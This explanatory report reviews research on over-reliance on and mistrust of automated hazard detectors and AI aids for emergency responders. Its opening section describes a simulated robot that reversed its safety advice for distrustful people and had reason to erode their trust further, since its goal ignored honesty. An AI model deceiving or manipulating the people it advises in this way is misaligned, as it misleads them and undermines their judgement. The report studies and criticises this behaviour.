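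### Advice shaped to a person's distrust

Designers could also have the software adjust its advice to the listener's likely reaction. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates this with a scout robot that recommends whether a person should wear protective gear at each of 15 sites. The robot estimates the person's trust, raising the estimate when its advice proves right and lowering it when the advice proves wrong. The model gives wrong advice twice the weight of right advice. The robot's goal is to limit injuries and lost time.

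The researchers compared two assumptions about people who distrust the robot, that they ignore its advice and use their own judgement or that they do the opposite of what it recommends. Suppose the robot estimates that a person will follow its advice with probability *t* and otherwise do the opposite. The person then takes the action the robot rates best with probability *t* if the robot recommends it, or 1 − *t* if the robot recommends the reverse. When *t* is 0.3, honest advice leads to that action 30 per cent of the time and reversed advice 70 per cent.

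The simulated robot therefore gave reversed advice whenever trust was low. It also had a reason to lower trust further, because a person who reliably does the opposite is as easy to steer as one who reliably obeys. The robot deceived people because its goal counted injuries and time but gave no value to honest advice, not because anyone programmed it to deceive. When it assumed that distrustful people would use their own judgement, it gained nothing by reversing its advice and did not do so.

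Guo and colleagues then added a reward for advice that matched whether a threat was present. The reward was large at the first sites and shrank towards the end. This removed most of the manipulation, but at the last site, where the reward had almost vanished and there was no future trust to protect, the robot still reversed its advice when trust was low.

The next table gives average mission scores over 10,000 simulated runs with an accurate robot and a person whose trust starts at 0.33. In both rows, the robot's model assumes that a distrustful person will do the opposite of what the robot recommends. The scores are penalties, so closer to zero is better.

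| Robot's goal | Person really does the opposite | Person really uses their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mission only | −768 | −809 |
| Mission and trust | −833 | −763 |

Reversed advice helped only when the robot's assumption about the person was correct. When the person used their own judgement, the robot scored best, at −711, if it had assumed this from the start. No human took part, and the evidence Guo and colleagues cite for such contrary behaviour comes from interactions between people. It is quite possible that few responders would behave this way towards a gas detector.

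Even if some responders did reject a robot's advice, reversing the advice to get them into the right gear would not support their judgement, because the robot would be using their override to control what they do. "No gear needed" from this robot may mean that it predicts a poison cloud, whereas a red light still reports that a reading has crossed a threshold. That difference remains even though every display influences people through its colours, its thresholds and the order of its messages.

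At an incident, such advice would also reach other people. A distrustful officer hears "no gear needed" and puts on a mask, as the robot predicted, while a colleague who trusts the robot hears the same message over the radio and walks in without one. If the software predicts that a commander will be sceptical, it can show her and everyone else on the channel more of the evidence, such as the sensor findings or the robot's past errors, without giving anyone a false report.

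## Over-reliance: following the system when it is wrong

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting on a sensor's alarm, from reliance, which means treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. This sense of "reliance" is narrow, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for it. Both responses are sensible if the sensor is accurate enough. Over-reliance means following alarms or silences more than their accuracy warrants.

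Suppose a cold store next to a care home has a fixed gas detector. One night the detector gives a false alarm, and the commander evacuates 60 residents into the cold. One falls on the steps and breaks a hip. Within an hour a second instrument finds no gas, and everyone involved knows the alarm was wrong. On another night an odourless gas leaks, but the detector gives no alarm. Two firefighters called to a jammed door go in without masks. Nobody has a reason to fetch a second instrument, so the crew may learn about the gas only when they start to feel ill.

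Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) explain in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* that frequent false alarms make people less willing to comply, while frequent misses make them watch the situation more closely for themselves. A crew using a detector with many false alarms and few misses could therefore come to doubt its alarms while still trusting it when it reports nothing.

Over-reliance has two related causes, automation bias and complacency. Automation bias means favouring the system's output over contrary information, as when a commander sees dead birds beside the loading bay but still believes the clear screen. Complacency means checking less, as when a commander never walks round to the loading bay because the screen is clear, and so has no contrary information to ignore. Better evidence on the display would help only someone who looks at it. Drnec and colleagues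 report that both problems tend to grow under a heavy workload, when people may rely on a poor system even though they say they distrust it.

### Why people accept a wrong output

Accepting an output takes less effort than checking it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from ten tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

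The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less often when correcting it takes extra effort. The extra step did reduce corrections, but it did not reduce accuracy, which was 68 per cent with the step and 66 per cent without it. A statistical model that allowed for other differences also found no effect on accuracy. The step made people less likely to reject figures, whether the figures were right or wrong. A fire service that required a written reason for every override would probably see fewer correct and fewer mistaken overrides, and the effect on accuracy would depend on whether its officers' overrides were mostly mistaken.

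Another cause of over-reliance is deference to a source that seems superior. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those who liked AI accepted more wrong figures, while the sceptics were more accurate overall even though they also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, which favoured participants inclined to reject them. With a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same scepticism could easily lower accuracy.

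A system's output also affects where people look. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) states that mental fatigue can lead people searching text or images to look only at what the AI has highlighted. If software draws a box around a drum in a drone image, an investigator may study the drum and miss the powder on the ground beside it.

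People may also feel that they share responsibility with the system, or with whoever chose it. There is less evidence for this, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. Research on blame suggests why people are particularly tempted to do nothing when the system raises no alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites studies in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action with the same outcome. An officer who did nothing because no alarm sounded can defend that decision more easily than one who closed a railway station on a hunch.

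### The evacuation robot

In the best-known experiment on over-reliance in an emergency, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology expected people to abandon a robot that they had just seen fail. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the 42 volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the study's real purpose. Each followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

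While the volunteers were in the room, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

The team's 2016 paper, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, reports that all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly minutes before. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018), a later account by some of the same researchers, covers all 42 participants, and the additional 16 were probably in the follow-up trials. When the robot had made no mistake, all 13 participants followed it, and when it had, 27 of 29 followed it or stood by it. The main result therefore rests on 13 people who had seen the robot fail.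 With so small a sample, up to a fifth of the population might still refuse to follow a robot after seeing it fail.

These people may not have chosen badly. The robot was pointing to a real exit, and the hallway they had used earlier was full of smoke. Someone who had watched the robot get lost might reasonably think it still had correct information about the fire's location. This explanation fits the follow-up trials less well, because some people still followed the robot's directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

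Trust may not be the right explanation either. Wagner et al. report that most participants had recognised the robot's earlier mistake, but many had not noticed the exit sign because they were watching the robot. Participants who saw only one way out did not weigh the robot's record against an alternative. Some said they had seen and smelled the smoke but had not felt in immediate danger, and some assumed the smoke was part of the experiment.

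#### Different results in simulations

By contrast, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found a significant loss of trust among people at computers after a single failure in a navigation task. In a simulated maze that Wagner et al. describe, one failure cut the share of people who chose to use the robot by 50 per cent when the task was to escape an emergency, and by 30 per cent when only a small bonus was at stake.

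Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* reports another virtual experiment, which varied the robot's record and the behaviour of other people. In some runs one robot led the participant to the exit, while in others stationary robots pointed the way from one corner to the next. The table lists these results alongside those from the real building.

| Setting | Followed a robot with no earlier mistake | Followed a robot that had made a mistake |
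|---|---|---|
| Real building with smoke | 13 of 13 | 27 of 29, including some who stood by it |
| Virtual office, robot leads the way | 75% | 60% |
| Same, with a crowd running the other way | 45% | Under 12% |
| Virtual office, robots point the way | 27% | 19% |
| Same, with a crowd running the other way | 2% | 3% |

The crowd had a larger effect than the robot's mistake. Participants in the real building had no crowd to follow, which limits what can be concluded from the experiment about fire crews, whose members can see what their colleagues are doing. The research group has since begun further physical trials. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that nearly 70 people had taken part by then and describes plans for runs in which actors ignore the robot's directions.

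### Cadets, the public and experts

Kahn and colleagues provide the closest comparison between people training for dangerous work and people without such training. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. An AI or a human analyst then usually recommended an answer, and the cadets could keep or change their own. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

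| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI's advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was correct, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The true difference in automation bias may be larger than the table shows, because only people whose first answer is right can switch to a wrong one, and the cadets probably started with more right answers. Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as a measure of rejected advice, but it is less informative because it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. If it excluded them, both groups would have rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations.

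The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. The cadets showed the pattern expected of calibrated trust, although they were responding to a label and not to the adviser's actual accuracy.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference, but they did not assign anyone to receive it. The cadets were also better at the task, answered three years later and came from a single institution, where 45 per cent of those invited took part. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores and AI background, and AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, so general knowledge of AI is a less likely explanation than something else about the cadets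 or their training. The experiment covered only wrong recommendations, so it offers no evidence about what cadets do when a system fails to warn them.

Ziadeh and Knoche's review supports a similar conclusion. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had little reason to care about tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used experts on tasks outside their normal work. Among studies where experts did their own kind of task, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

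The pattern is plausible, but the review counts studies instead of pooling their effects, and its breakdown adds up to ten positive studies instead of nine. The studies also differed in their tasks as well as their participants. Most of those that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present condition and may make anyone rely more on the system.

### Whether the findings apply to trained responders

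None of these experiments tested responders at a hazardous scene. Whether the results apply to responders depends on how their situation differs from that of a student or an online worker.

Expertise probably protects people best against errors they can see. In the greenhouse gas experiment, Beck and colleagues found that participants caught 82 per cent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77 per cent of the figures taken from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. An experienced fire officer would similarly notice that a reading came from the wrong building. But if a laser spectrometer has matched a harmless solvent to a toxic chemical in its library, the same officer may need a chemist to recognise the mistake.

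Higher stakes should give responders more reason to check the system than the study participants had. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total, and the online workers could win 75 pence if they finished in the top tenth. That bonus had no clear effect on accuracy, but it is weak evidence of how people behave when a colleague could die. High stakes can also reasonably increase compliance with alarms, because ignoring a real one may be disastrous. They do much less to prevent reliance on the system's silence, since a crew that believes a building is safe does not know that anything is at stake.

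The effect of time pressure is harder to judge. The cadets did fairly well with only seconds to look, but they had practised and could compare each picture with a guide. Wagner et al. cite research showing that people in emergencies become passive and willing to accept instructions. Responders train to act in such conditions, so they may well be less passive than students surprised by smoke. Many chemical incidents also last for hours, which gives responders time to check a detection with a second instrument if they think to do so.

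Complacency may be greater at real incidents than in experiments because errors are rarer. About half of the AI's recommendations to the cadets were wrong, which gave them good reason to stay alert. When the hypothetical sensor from the earlier example is silent at the station, it is wrong only about once in 20,000 times, so a worker there could spend a whole career without encountering such an error. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that automation bias caused more errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied.

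Incomplete feedback makes this worse, because a crew may never find out that a silence was wrong. At the casualty scenes in the earlier example, 15 of the 701 silences were wrong. If only five of those were discovered, experience would make officers overconfident, because they would think the chance of the hazard after a silence was 0.7 per cent when it was 2.1 per cent.

Experiments with students and online workers therefore probably exaggerate how often trained responders follow a wrong alarm or recommendation that conflicts with what they can see. The same experiments may understate how often responders assume there is no hazard when the system fails to raise an alarm, which none of them measured directly.

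### When following a fallible system is the best policy

Following a system that turns out to be wrong is not always a mistake in judgement. Suppose software sorts rooms into safe and dangerous and is right 90 per cent of the time for both kinds. An officer is right 70 per cent of the time, and the officer's errors are independent of the software's. In 100 rooms, they will disagree on about 34, and the software will be right about 27 of those.

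If the officer always follows the software, she makes 10 errors instead of 30. In seven of those ten, her own first judgement was right. An inquiry that examined only those seven would conclude that she had repeatedly deferred to a machine when she knew better, but she would have made 20 more errors if she had trusted herself whenever they disagreed. People do sometimes trust themselves too much. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants rejected recommendations that they knew were 85 per cent accurate. They chose their own answers instead, which were right only about 25 per cent of the time.

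The calculation changes when one error does much more harm than the other. Suppose half of the rooms are dangerous. If the software rates a room safe and the officer thinks it is dangerous, the software is probably right, but there is still a 21 per cent chance of danger. That is ten times the 2 per cent threshold for wearing a protective suit, so she should wear one. If the software reports danger and she disagrees, the chance of danger is 79 per cent, so she should wear one then too. For protective equipment, the best policy is often to follow an alarm, but not to rely on the absence of one when there is a specific reason to worry.

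Drnec and colleagues report that most people continue to use and benefit from automation with a predictable error rate of up to about 30 per cent. That rate may be good enough for software that suggests where to look first, but it would be far too high for a detector if crews go without masks when it gives no alarm.

Investigators cannot tell from the outcome alone whether someone relied on a system too much. A worker who walks into the station without a suit after the sensor gives no alarm has made a sensible decision, even in the very rare case where the hazard is present. But if a crew at the casualty scene takes off its suits because the sensor is silent, it has over-relied on the sensor, even though nothing will happen about 98 times in 100. Investigators should therefore ask what information the crew had at the time and what it could easily have obtained.

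### Remedies that researchers have tested

Showing people that a system can fail has had mixed results as a remedy for over-reliance. In the simulations, people followed the system less after seeing it fail, but in the smoke-filled building, earlier failures made little difference. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, and this made no significant difference to how people treated the next seven. The effect of demonstrating a detector's faults before a shift might fade just as quickly. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people stay more alert when errors occur throughout the work, which is a reason to include wrong outputs in training exercises.

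Explanations can make over-reliance worse. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues simulated an office in which a robot that had already lost its way offered to lead people to an exit while a crowd ran in the other direction.

| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
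| The invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The invitation, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The invitation, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The empty explanation about being a robot did not produce a statistically significant rise compared with no message, but the last two messages did. The most persuasive message was false, because both exits were the same distance away, and participants could not check it. People working with the faulty scout robot, by contrast, could check the sensor findings that helped them by comparing the findings with one another and with what they met inside the building. An explanation on a commander's screen should therefore include something the commander can verify, such as the location and time of a reading.

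Asking people to form their own view first has better support. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on an AI if they see its recommendation before forming a hypothesis, and that forming one first can lead to more appropriate use and more accurate decisions. A commander could write down what she expects to find in the loading bay before she opens the robot's assessment. This takes a little time and gives her something to compare with the output, but it helps only if she already has some independent information.

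Another remedy is to make the system withhold its answer when it is uncertain, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) found that withholding uncertain answers spared clinicians some bad advice, but they missed more cases they should have caught. At a hazardous scene, a missed hazard could lead responders to enter without protection. If a detector withholds an uncertain result, its screen should show "no result, treat as unchecked" so that nobody mistakes the missing answer for an all-clear.

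## Mistrust: ignoring the system when it is right

Responders can also make the opposite error, mistrust, by discounting a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. Under the cost rule, ignoring an alarm is an error only if the probability of the hazard exceeds the threshold for the action in question. In the earlier example, the 4.5 per cent chance of a hazard after an alarm at the station justified protective suits but not an evacuation. Sending in a team without suits would therefore show mistrust, while keeping the station open would be justified scepticism.

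An officer may also have a specific reason to doubt an alarm, such as knowing that workers are wheeling granite past a radiation detector. A general feeling that the detector "always goes off" is a much weaker reason. The 4.5 per cent figure already accounts for the sensor's false alarms, so an officer who lowers it further because of them counts them twice.

### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people respond to alarms more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) attributes the many false alarms to the fail-safe approach, in which designers set the alarm threshold very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. The slightest deviation from normal then sets off an alarm, and most alarms are false.

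Suppose the manufacturer of the hypothetical sensor takes this approach and raises its sensitivity from 95 to 99 per cent, which also raises the false-alarm rate from 2 to 10 per cent. In 100,000 checks at the station, the sensor catches 99 of the 100 hazards instead of 95, but it gives 9,990 false alarms instead of 1,998. After an alarm, the chance of a hazard is only 1 per cent, below the 2 per cent threshold for suits. Staff who stopped putting on suits would be following the cost rule, even though the manufacturer changed the setting to protect them.

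Even a small loss of attention can cancel the gain. If staff used to act on every alarm and now ignore 5 per cent of the real ones, they act on about 94 hazards instead of 95. Manufacturers still have a reason to prefer the low threshold, because an inquiry is probably more likely to blame them for a missed hazard than for a crew that has started ignoring alarms.

### An accurate aid that students underused

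People can underuse a system even when false alarms are uncommon. Wiczorek and Meyer asked 80 students at Tel Aviv University to act as quality inspectors. Each picture showed vertical bars whose length gave an uncertain indication of whether a product was faulty. Half of the products were faulty. One second later, an aid recommended sorting the product out (red) or letting it pass (green). Both kinds of advice were correct 90 per cent of the time for half of the students and 70 per cent of the time for the others. Students gained ten points for each right decision and lost ten for each wrong one, and their points served as tickets in a cash lottery.

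The students first worked alone, then practised with the aid on 80 pictures, and finally judged 200 pictures with its help. During practice, everyone learned whether each decision was right, but only half of the students got this feedback in the main test. The researchers measured how well people told faulty products from good ones. The table shows the average scores as approximate percentages of correct decisions, calculated on the assumption that people did not lean towards either answer.

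| | With the 90% aid | With the 70% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 81% | 81% |
| Aid alone | 90% | 70% |
| Together, without feedback | 84% | 79% |
| Together, with feedback | 89% | 79% |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students working alone. They made about 32 mistakes in 200 pictures, whereas always following the aid's advice would have led to about 20. As a result, they lost roughly 240 of the 1,600 points they could have earned by following it. Feedback removed most of this loss by making students follow both the red and the green advice more closely. With the weaker aid, students did worse than they had alone, and feedback did not help.

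The results only partly fit the common explanation that people compare their trust in a system with their confidence in themselves and follow whichever is higher. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated their confidence after working alone at 3.48 and their trust in the better aid at 3.35, although the aid made only about half as many mistakes as they did. But they still followed some of the weaker aid's advice, despite rating their trust in it at only 2.53, and their confidence did not predict how much they used either aid.

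Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students treated the aid as a teammate, so they felt obliged to accept some of its advice and to contribute something themselves, regardless of whether they or the aid was better at the task. If so, telling officers to be less sure of themselves would help less than dividing the work clearly between them and the instrument.

Feedback also raised students' confidence in the decisions they made with the better aid, from 3.2 to 4.0. It did not significantly change their trust ratings, although the paper's abstract lists an increase in trust. Even after a practice round of 80 pictures with feedback, students did not make full use of a good aid once the feedback stopped. Fire crews are in a similar position if they learn the right answers in exercises but seldom find out what caused an alarm at work. However, the students faced no danger, and hazards are much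 rarer at a station than faulty products were in this experiment.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A Danish trial tested alerts on dispatchers answering real emergency calls, though not on responders at hazardous scenes. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) studied a program that monitored calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second, the program estimated the probability that the caller was describing a cardiac arrest. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the trial randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the program gave no reasons for its predictions.

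The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests for which the program had produced an alert, whether or not the dispatcher saw it.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Dispatcher started instructions for resuscitation | 64.8% | 61.9% |

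Showing dispatchers the alert made no significant difference to how often or how quickly they recognised an arrest. Recognition took about as long with the alert as without it (see the two times in the table), which is the clearest sign that dispatchers made little use of it. Those who saw the alert never recognised 22 of the 318 arrests.

The trial could have missed a useful effect, though. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 per cent of these arrests, so they could have improved by at most 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the true effect between 2 points worse and 7 points better.

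#### Whether the dispatchers were wrong

About 82 per cent of the alerts were false. Because dispatchers recognised most of the real arrests anyway, the alerts are better judged by what would have changed if dispatchers had also followed the ones they disagreed with. Across both groups, following those alerts would have caught another 54 arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response, an increase of 2.7 per cent in ambulance dispatches.

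That is about 28 needless responses for each additional arrest. If none of the 54 patients had already received a full response, an alert that a dispatcher had not acted on had only about a 3 per cent chance of being right. By the cost rule, sending a full response was worthwhile only if failing to send one to a cardiac arrest was more than 28 times as bad as sending one needlessly.

Recognising an arrest does not guarantee survival. If recognition raised the chance of survival by 5 percentage points (an invented figure), the city would send about 560 additional ambulances for each life saved. That may well be worthwhile when ambulances are available, but a dispatcher would not obviously be wrong to hesitate when they are all busy.

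Asking the caller again whether the patient is breathing normally takes only a few seconds, so a 3 per cent chance is enough to justify it. The trial's instructions gave dispatchers only two options, to ignore the alert or to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers needed more training and the program needed to give fewer false alerts. A third option, to ask one more question, might have made the existing alerts more useful.

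### Motion alarms that colleagues learned to ignore

Many firefighters wear a personal alert safety system (PASS), an alarm that sounds if the wearer stays still for too long. It is meant to bring help to someone who has collapsed, but it also produces nuisance alarms when a healthy firefighter stands waiting for orders. Fire Engineering's *National Fire Fighter Near-Miss Reporting System*, a trade press column, calls the alarm "an often ignored signal" and points out that the device is working as designed, because it detects a lack of movement, not danger.

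In October 2008, a 24-year-old volunteer firefighter in Alabama entered a burning house alone, got lost in the smoke and died. According to *Volunteer Fire Fighter Dies While Lost in Residential Structure Fire* (2009), a report by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, other firefighters had left their air packs on the ground with the alarms sounding, and nobody reacted. The noise may have made it harder for searchers to tell whether an alarm was coming from inside the house. The investigators called the lack of reaction a symptom of "desensitization".

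An alarm that sounds constantly outside the house gives a searcher no information about whether someone has collapsed inside. It can also drown out the alarm of someone who has. But NIOSH never established whether anyone heard the victim's own alarm. It identified inadequate training, too few firefighters and the lack of an incident command system as the key contributing factors, so we cannot conclude that he would have lived if his colleagues had responded to the alarms.

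An older survey suggests that such indifference was common. In *Distress Alert Signals from Personal Alert Safety Systems Devices*, Adams (2001) reports answers from 32 firefighters and chief officers in one Florida county. Of these, 28 reported motion alarms that conveyed no urgency, and 26 reported alarms that did not change what crews were doing. Most of those whose devices had to be switched on by hand said they left the devices off because they were a nuisance. This is a more serious result of mistrust than ignoring an alarm, because colleagues cannot respond to a device that is off.

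Adams suspected that false activations had conditioned firefighters to ignore the distress tone. He tested this by playing recordings from fires to a small group attached to a polygraph, which measures breathing, sweating and heart rate. Firefighters generally showed no bodily reaction to the tone, but neither did people from outside the fire service. If false alarms had taught the firefighters to ignore it, the others should have reacted more strongly. The result therefore better supports another possibility Adams discusses, that the tone itself does not sound urgent.

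Some alarms go unanswered because responders cannot hear or locate them, not because of mistrust. Dickinson (2006), of the US Fire Administration, warned that high temperatures could make the alarm too quiet to stand out from the noise of a fire. In a fatal apartment fire in Massachusetts, several firefighters heard a motion alarm but could not locate it, according to NIOSH's *Career Fire Fighter Dies during Fire-Fighting Operations*. An investigator who finds that nobody responded to an alarm should therefore first ask whether anyone could hear and locate it.

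The trade site FireRescue1 calls for a change of culture in which firefighters who hear the alarm immediately assume that a colleague needs help. This is hard to sustain if nearly every alarm comes from someone standing still or from a discarded air pack. After the Alabama fire, NIOSH recommended training firefighters to investigate alarms and adopting procedures for properly shutting down air packs when they are taken off. Shutting down the packs makes it more realistic to expect firefighters to investigate, because each remaining alarm is more likely to be real.

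### What responders say they would do

Interviews can reveal why people mistrust a system, which a count of ignored alarms cannot. Eversdijk, van der Eerden and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating smartwatch-based out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection into resuscitation systems*, held focus groups with 15 Dutch community responders, volunteers whom an app sends to nearby cardiac arrests. They discussed a planned system in which a smartwatch would detect its wearer's cardiac arrest and raise the alarm itself. The volunteers expected more false alarms but said they would keep responding. One was less sure they would still rush over "after 20 false alarms".

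A run of 20 false alarms is weaker evidence against a system than it may seem. If one alert in 20 were real, a volunteer would still have a 36 per cent chance of getting 20 false alarms first. Many volunteers would probably consider one real alert in 20 worth the trips, since ignoring it could mean that someone dies alone.

The volunteers also wanted to know when an alert came from a watch, so that they could prepare for a locked door or a patient with nobody nearby. Eversdijk and colleagues warn that volunteers might respond less often if they took this information to mean that the alert was probably false. The volunteers' accounts of their past behaviour are more informative than their predictions. One said that arriving after the ambulance several times had made them more selective about which alerts to accept. This suggests that wasted trips can change behaviour even when every alert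 was real.

Firefighters had similar concerns about AI advice. Richio (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI Decision Support in the Philadelphia Fire Department*, interviewed 12 members of the department, one of whom called the department "technology-resistant". The interviewees valued better information about buildings, hazards and crew positions, but insisted that the incident commander should make the final decision. Several feared that officers would come to depend on the software and lose their own skills. They recommended introducing it slowly, starting with administrative work, because a failure during a rushed introduction could destroy trust.

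These concerns do not show that the firefighters would ignore a correct warning. The department was still at an early stage with AI, so the firefighters were mostly describing what they expected. Richio belonged to the department and knew most of the participants, some of whom may have given the answers they thought he wanted. The Dutch volunteers were unusually experienced and motivated, and some found it hard to imagine how they would respond to automatic alerts.

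Interviews like these can identify practical problems that designers have overlooked and suggest what to test, but they cannot establish how common a view is among responders or how often someone who holds it would ignore a real alarm. A department could find that out by recording how responders react to alarms in exercises and then asking them about the ones they ignored.

### When a good outcome raises trust in the same robot

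Many studies and exercises end by asking people to rate how much they trusted the system. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) found that such ratings may partly reflect how well people's own decisions turned out. The paper reanalysed two experiments with a simulated scout robot. The first was the faulty-camera experiment described earlier. In the second, each person visited 45 locations with one of three versions of a robot that learned from its mistakes. Everyone with the same version received the same sequence of right and wrong advice, so any difference in their results came from their choices to follow or reject it.

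Afterwards, participants rated the robot's ability, integrity and benevolence, which included whether it was concerned about their welfare. The researchers controlled for the robot's version and how often each person followed its advice. In both experiments, people who had made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent. In the second, ten more correct choices were associated with a benevolence rating about one point higher on a scale from 1 to 7. The results for ability and integrity were mixed.

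Gurney and colleagues suggest that people who felt good about the mission may have transferred that feeling to the robot, or that people who did badly may have found it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves. Some people may also have understood the robot better, and so both chose better and liked it more. The data cannot separate these explanations because the study did not randomly assign people to do well or badly. The effect was also limited, since the statistical models explained only about a tenth of the variation in benevolence ratings.

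Even so, the finding is a good reason not to judge a detector by trust ratings alone. If two crews test the same detector with the same readings and one happens to make better decisions, that crew may rate the detector more highly. A fire service that surveyed only that crew might then buy the detector for the wrong reason. The inspection experiment shows a different problem. Feedback made students use a good aid more but did not significantly raise their trust ratings.

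A fire service would learn more from the drills suggested earlier, in which the system is sometimes wrong. If it also wants ratings, it should collect them before crews learn their results. A high rating from a crew that ignored many correct alarms would reveal a problem that a survey alone would not.

### Misses, false alarms and recovery

Misses and false alarms change people's behaviour in different ways, as the previous section described, and may also differ in how much harm they do.

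Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, tested the effects of missed hazards and false alarms on drivers watching short videos from real cars. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard and beeps warned of it in four cases out of five, so the system missed some hazards but never gave a false alarm. Warnings made drivers respond faster, by about 400 milliseconds when the beep came half a second early. When the system missed a hazard, drivers were no slower than in a separate round without any warnings, so the misses did not seem to harm them.

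In the second experiment, only half of the videos contained a hazard, and some of the warning beeps were false. The warnings were correct 80 per cent of the time for one group of drivers and 50 per cent of the time for the other. Neither group responded to hazards faster than without warnings.

This suggests that false alarms do more damage than misses, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Hazards were less common in the second, and drivers had to decide whether there was a hazard instead of only which side it was on. The drivers were also right about 93 per cent of the time, so a warning could not improve their accuracy much.

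Earlier studies disagree about how much harm false alarms do. Song and Wolfe cite simulator experiments in which drivers braked sooner with imperfect warnings than with none, even when more than 20 per cent of the warnings were false. Several studies that found little loss of compliance had exposed people to eight or fewer false alarms, while Song and Wolfe's drivers heard at least 20. In one experiment, drivers who had learned from false alarms to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a critical hazard. This benefit would be a poor reason for a fire crew to tolerate false alarms, because a crew that ignores its detector has little else to warn it of a gas it cannot see.

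None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether mistrust fades after a system improves. Trust is likely to recover slowly if people stop investigating alarms, because they then have no way to discover the improvement. Suppose a repair raises the share of a detector's alarms that are real from 5 to 30 per cent, but the crew thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the repair worked. If the crew investigates the next ten alarms and three are real, Bayes' rule raises that estimate to about 74 per cent, whereas ignoring all ten would leave it at 10 per cent.

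At one alarm a month, a single station would need ten months to collect that evidence. Twenty stations with the same repaired detector could collect it in about two weeks if they investigated every alarm and shared the results.

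## How responders check an alarm before and while they act

Crews can learn how reliable a detector is only if someone determines what set off each alarm, a process called adjudication. The cause may be a dangerous source, a harmless one or an instrument fault. The most complete published procedures are for radiation alarms, probably because police and customs officers encounter so many harmless radiation sources.

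### From the alarm to release or escalation

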